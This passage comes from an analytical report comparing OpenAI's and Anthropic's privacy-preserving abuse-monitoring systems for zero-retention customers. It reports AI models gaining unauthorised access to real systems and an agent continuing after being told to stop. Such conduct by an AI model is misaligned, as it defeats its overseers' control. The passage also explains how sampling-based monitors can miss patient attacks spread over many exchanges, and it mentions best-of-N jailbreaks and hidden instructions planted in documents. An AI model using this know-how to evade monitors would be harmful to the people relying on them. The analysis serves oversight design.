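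Willing's headline describes the change as dropping the retention requirement, which is true only of the temporary arrangement. The Stack points out that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Popular AI distinguishes where a compulsory copy is kept from whether there is one, and EFS changes only where it is kept. For everyone else, the 30-day rule remains the default, and since November 9 it has also covered Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

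The temporary arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement a few weeks earlier that retention was essential. The extra risk may be small, because Anthropic chooses who qualifies and internal applications probably attract fewer attackers than public ones. But the timing suggests that competition and customers' objections also influenced the decision.

Both systems are now in use. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyer's guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's current terms refer customers to an appendix of the technical white paper it promised in August. Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). EFS works with Claude on Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, but not yet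 on Microsoft Foundry.

### Why the providers want to compare requests

Safety systems under ordinary ZDR check each request as it arrives. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but not the exchanges themselves. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what such checks can miss (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either could be ordinary research, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

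A provider can gain a lot by combining weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of question is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. After one such question, the odds that the account is an attacker's are only 3 to 100,000. If each question is independent evidence, ten of them multiply the original odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which raises the probability to about 37%, and twelve raise it to about 84%.

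A real user's questions are not independent, since a security researcher who asks one will often ask the next. Ten questions would therefore be weaker evidence than this suggests. Even at 37%, most alerts would be false alarms, so someone has to read the exchanges before acting.

Anthropic has also described real attacks that ran across sessions. Its September threat report covered an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. A filter might classify each variation as odd but harmless, but the whole series is easy to recognise.

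Both companies cite misbehaviour by the models as well as misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company's most capable models bring the potential for "autonomous misbehavior". Anthropic had already reported three incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A monitor that received only the agent's latest action might find nothing wrong, because the order to stop came earlier.

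### How Private Safety Processing works

Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, together with OpenAI's own description, gives the following sequence for a customer with ZDR:

1. Automated classifiers check each exchange, as they already did under ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the software encrypts the prompt and the answer.
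3. The software writes this record to the customer's own storage with Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together.
5. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and uses these to decide whether to act against the account.

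The customer can then investigate in its own systems. It can share the exchange with OpenAI to appeal or to help with an investigation, but it doesn't have to.

If the customer also manages an encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the records. OpenAI does something similar for content stored on its own servers, where a master key in the customer's key system protects the data key that OpenAI generates. A customer-held key prevents OpenAI's staff from opening the records by themselves, but OpenAI's software can still read the text, since automated review requires access to it.

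Storing only some exchanges keeps the number of records small, but it could let a patient attacker go undetected. Suppose the classifiers refer none of the attacker's exchanges, the sampling rule picks 1% of traffic at random (an invented figure), and the later review can use only stored records. An attack spread over 20 exchanges would then leave at least two records only 1.7% of the time, and one spread over 200 exchanges would do so 60% of the time. OpenAI can raise these chances a great deal by having its classifiers refer anything mildly suspicious.

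OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after written notice. Under Private Retention, it keeps encrypted records on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which is reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep exchanges that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. OpenAI's promise of ZDR for advanced models is therefore less absolute than its August announcement implied.

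### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS seems to store more than PSP does. The customer keeps the inputs and outputs in its own Amazon or Google storage, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners retain a copy after the transfer. The customer decides who may open the files, logs each access and encrypts the files with its own keys. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer can check how Anthropic uses those keys and withdraw its access to them.

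Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, among other things. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team opens the flagged transcripts itself and reports back to Anthropic.

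On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its environment. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations under any version of EFS, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train its models or classifiers. If a classifier misses an attack, Anthropic therefore can't simply add that conversation to the classifier's training examples.

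In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research described the dispute as being over who holds the evidence. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has largely moved to OpenAI's position. The main remaining difference is that OpenAI receives a category and severity directly, while Anthropic relies on the customer's team to report its findings.

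Gogia considers this kind of monitoring entirely feasible but hard to verify. A white paper can explain the design, but customers also need to know that the software reading their data matches it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes technical checks such as remote attestation, in which a computer proves what software it is running. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* also lists problems that such designs still face, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the provider may need to change a detector quickly, while customers want to inspect every change.

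### What the monitors would miss at the insurer

Suppose the insurer's assistant starts discouraging valid claims because it imitates a set of old letters. Neither system seems likely to flag this, because it involves no malware, stolen password or disobeyed order to stop. They would probably also miss a summary that leaves out an empty house or an answer based on a repealed rule. These systems could catch an agent that breaks into a database, but most of the failures that retrieval makes likely are much harder to detect.

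The retention period is another limit. If the assistant gives 50 bad answers a year, a 30-day window will contain about four of them among some 4,000 good ones. A claimant may not complain until months later, after the record has expired. Neither system prevents the insurer from keeping its own log for longer.

A single customer's records also can't show that other customers have the same problem. A dishonest repair firm might send estimates containing the same hidden instruction to thirty insurers. Both companies want to detect activity across accounts, but they don't say in their announcements whether the automated review compares records across customers. If it doesn't, each insurer will have to find the hidden instruction on its own.

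### Confidentiality and commercial interests

Regulated customers have reasons to object to a provider keeping a copy of their data even if no one reads it. Before a bank can let another company store its clients' data, it may have to notify those clients, change contracts and set up audits. Strict rules also govern who may read privileged legal papers, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports. Anthropic found that many of these customers accepted the case for monitoring but wanted their own staff, who already had the training and clearance, to review the alerts.

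The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets a company use an outside processor under suitable conditions, so Willing's statement that storing such data violates the law is too strong as a general claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* seems more accurate in describing retention by a provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules on health and financial records.

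These objections are strongest when the data are about people other than the customer. The insurer can accept a risk to its own manual, but a claimant who sends in medical records never agreed to let an AI company hold them for a month.

Everyone involved also has money at stake. The Wall Street Journal interpreted OpenAI's preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was among the first to test it. Anthropic accepted a commercial cost when it introduced the 30-day rule, which is some evidence that it believed in the security case, but that cost then gave it a reason to find an alternative. Some of the praise for EFS in Anthropic's announcement comes from companies that helped design it, and the cloud companies charge customers for the extra storage.

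Customers also have an interest in holding the evidence. If an alert concerns a fault that the insurer's own letters caused, the insurer investigates itself and decides how much to tell the provider. An employee's honest report could create work, embarrassment or a legal claim. Under the June rule, Anthropic's approved reviewers could at least have read a flagged exchange themselves.

Monitoring also costs money because the insurer needs staff to review alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes this staffing need for regulated firms generally. A large bank already has people who do this work around the clock, but a small insurer may not read a weekend alert until Monday, when an agent could have been misbehaving for two days.

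### Would firms use retrieval without the training ban?

If no-training commitments were the main reason for using retrieval, firms would use it much less once they allowed training. To test this, the insurer can imagine letting the provider add the claims manual to a shared model's training data.

The next model might appear months later, after the manual had changed. The manual would be such a tiny share of the training data that the model might not learn its details reliably, and if it did, it could repeat them to a competitor. Handlers would have no page to check an answer against. The training data also wouldn't include a letter that arrived that morning. The insurer would still need retrieval for almost everything it now uses retrieval for.

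Private fine-tuning would avoid the competitor problem, and a no-training commitment usually permits it. Like OpenAI's terms, an older version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* offered both private fine-tuning and a no-training commitment. The commitment therefore can't explain why customers under such terms chose retrieval over a private copy. Updates and access are better explanations. With retrieval, if a quarterly revision changes 100 of the manual's 2,000 pages, the insurer has to reprocess only about 5% of its corpus.

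Retention limits probably influence the choice between fine-tuning and retrieval more than training bans do. OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover hosted fine-tuning, so a customer that insists on ZDR throughout can't upload a training set. The customer can still use retrieval if it runs the search on its own machines, and ZDR can cover the embeddings that OpenAI computes for it. This steers the customer towards retrieval, which a training ban without a retention limit would not do.

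The commitment encourages retrieval in one way, by making businesses willing to send documents to a provider. The Next Web quotes the security chief of Glean, which builds on OpenAI's models, as saying that the no-training commitment and ZDR give the company the confidence to do so. Without such promises, some firms would run an open model on their own machines, many of them still using retrieval, and others would keep their most sensitive files away from AI. So the commitment probably affects how much confidential material reaches hosted models more than it affects whether that material arrives through weights or context.

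Allowing training would make a bigger difference to the provider's next model. The provider could find real cases in which retrieved pages weakened a refusal or a summary dropped a rule, and train against them, but people or software would first have to identify the bad answers. A model trained to imitate unfiltered logs could learn the old mistakes, along with any bad habits common to many insurers' letters.

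### Substitutes for the lost feedback

Some customers agree to share data. When individual users allow training, Anthropic keeps their chats and coding sessions for up to five years and uses them partly to detect harmful content more accurately and with fewer false alarms. The coding sessions are probably the most useful for the problems discussed here, because agents in them read files, call tools and work from summaries of long conversations. But few individual users search a 2,000-page claims manual or read letters from strangers requesting money. Businesses can opt in to sharing their API data with OpenAI, but those with the most sensitive records are presumably the least likely to do so.

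Synthetic documents can fill some of this gap. A provider could invent an insurer and write its manual, its claims files and its evasive old letters. It could include a repealed rule, a hidden instruction and a ban on discussing claims with third parties, then train a model to handle them properly. Because the provider wrote the documents, it would know the right answers. *SafeSearch* results suggest that such training can preserve refusals during retrieval, at least in small models.

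A provider can write synthetic documents only for failures it has already thought of. These documents can also exaggerate a problem, as Augenstein warned about knowledge conflicts. They are therefore better for training against known faults than for finding new ones or estimating how often faults happen.

Customers can find new failures in their own tests and report them without sharing the original data. An insurer, for example, could replace the names, amounts and policy wording with invented ones, check that the assistant still fails, and send the rewritten case to the provider. The check matters because rewriting can remove whatever caused the failure, as neutral vocabulary largely did in the experiments by Nawal and colleagues.

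The insurer would have to run these tests on its own machines if it wanted ZDR throughout, since OpenAI's hosted evaluation tool isn't eligible either. The insurer would also bear the whole cost, while every customer of the improved model would benefit. A provider could offset that cost by paying for good reports or offering a discount. The reports that security teams already send back after an EFS alert could also include rewritten examples, if both sides agreed in advance how the provider may use them.

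Limited signals could help OpenAI detect problems, but would help much less in fixing them. OpenAI could compare how often each category of alert occurs before and after it releases a new model. If the number of alerts about agents ignoring an order to stop doubled after a release, OpenAI would know that something had gone wrong, but it would need examples to find out what.

No single customer can supply the 500 cases a year that a provider with access to everyone's answers would have, though a trade body might come closer. While designing EFS, Anthropic consulted one such body, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. A similar group for insurers could collect rewritten failures from all its members, notice that thirty members had received the same doctored repair estimate, and send the provider one clean example.
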